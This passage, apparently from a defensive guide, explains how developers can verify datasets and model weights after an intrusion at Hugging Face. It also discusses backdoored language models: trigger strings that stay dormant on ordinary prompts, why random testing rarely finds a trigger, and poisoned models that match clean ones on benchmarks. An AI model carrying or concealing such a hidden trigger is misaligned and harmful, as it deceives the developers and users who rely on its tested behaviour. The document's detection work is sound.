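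The dates of the intrusion determine which digests and backups can serve as a baseline. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports Hugging Face's later correction that the recovered campaign lasted about four and a half days, from 9 to 13 July, but the agents were inside the company's infrastructure for only the last two and a half. By that account, a copy from 10 July would be safe to compare with, but a copy from before 9 July is a better choice because the logs are incomplete. Anyone who downloaded a model from Hugging Face before then can hash it and compare it with the current version without relying on the company's logs.

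Hugging Face used AI models to analyse the logs, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. A developer should choose and test such a model before it needs one.

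Hugging Face said on 16 July that it was working with outside forensic specialists. When noze wrote its summary, no independent investigator had publicly confirmed the company's findings.

### When there is no trusted baseline

Some developers will discover an intrusion before they have built any manifests. Others will have manifests that they can't rely on, for example because an intruder controlled the origin, the log and the signing service for a month. They can't show that a file is unchanged, but they can look for evidence in several places:

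- **Older or outside copies.** An offline backup, a supplier's published hashes or a partner's download may predate the intrusion. Two copies that reached their owners by separate routes are better evidence than ten that came from the same origin.
- **Rebuilding.** If the raw data is trustworthy, engineers can rerun the filters on clean machines and compare the output. They can rebuild software from reviewed source code in the same way.
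- **Neighbouring checkpoints.** If an earlier save is trustworthy, replaying the steps after it can show whether the next one follows from it.
- **The contents.** Investigators can search a corpus for odd strings that recur in unrelated documents, or for text dated after the corpus was supposedly finished. This may find a clumsy edit, but a careful one will look like everything else on the web.

If these checks don't resolve the mismatch, the developer can discard the artefact or accept it and record the doubt. To accept it, the developer hashes and signs its current state as a new baseline and notes that its history before that date is unverified.

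When investigating weights, developers may also test the model's behaviour, which is a good way to confirm a specific suspicion. In the case of shard 41,207, engineers can put the odd string from the 300 documents into prompts for the save at step 869,736 and for a later one. If only the later model responds strangely, the altered text probably had an effect. If both respond normally, the string may have an effect only as part of a longer phrase, or the model may need more training before the effect appears.

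Without a suspect string, the tests can show much less. If 10,000 varied prompts produce no bad responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the model misbehaves on fewer than 0.03% of prompts like those. But a backdoor is designed to stay inactive on ordinary prompts. If the trigger is a random string of six lower-case letters, there are about 309 million possibilities, so trying 10,000 of them has about a 1 in 31,000 chance of including the right one.

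Good benchmark scores don't rule out a hidden behaviour, since the poisoned models that Hu and colleagues trained scored as well as the clean one. Comparing the model with an older, trusted version is also inconclusive, because legitimate training changes a model's answers too. If a developer has no clean save to replace a suspect checkpoint, and good test results are the only evidence that it is safe, they should retrain before using the model anywhere a hidden behaviour could do serious harm.
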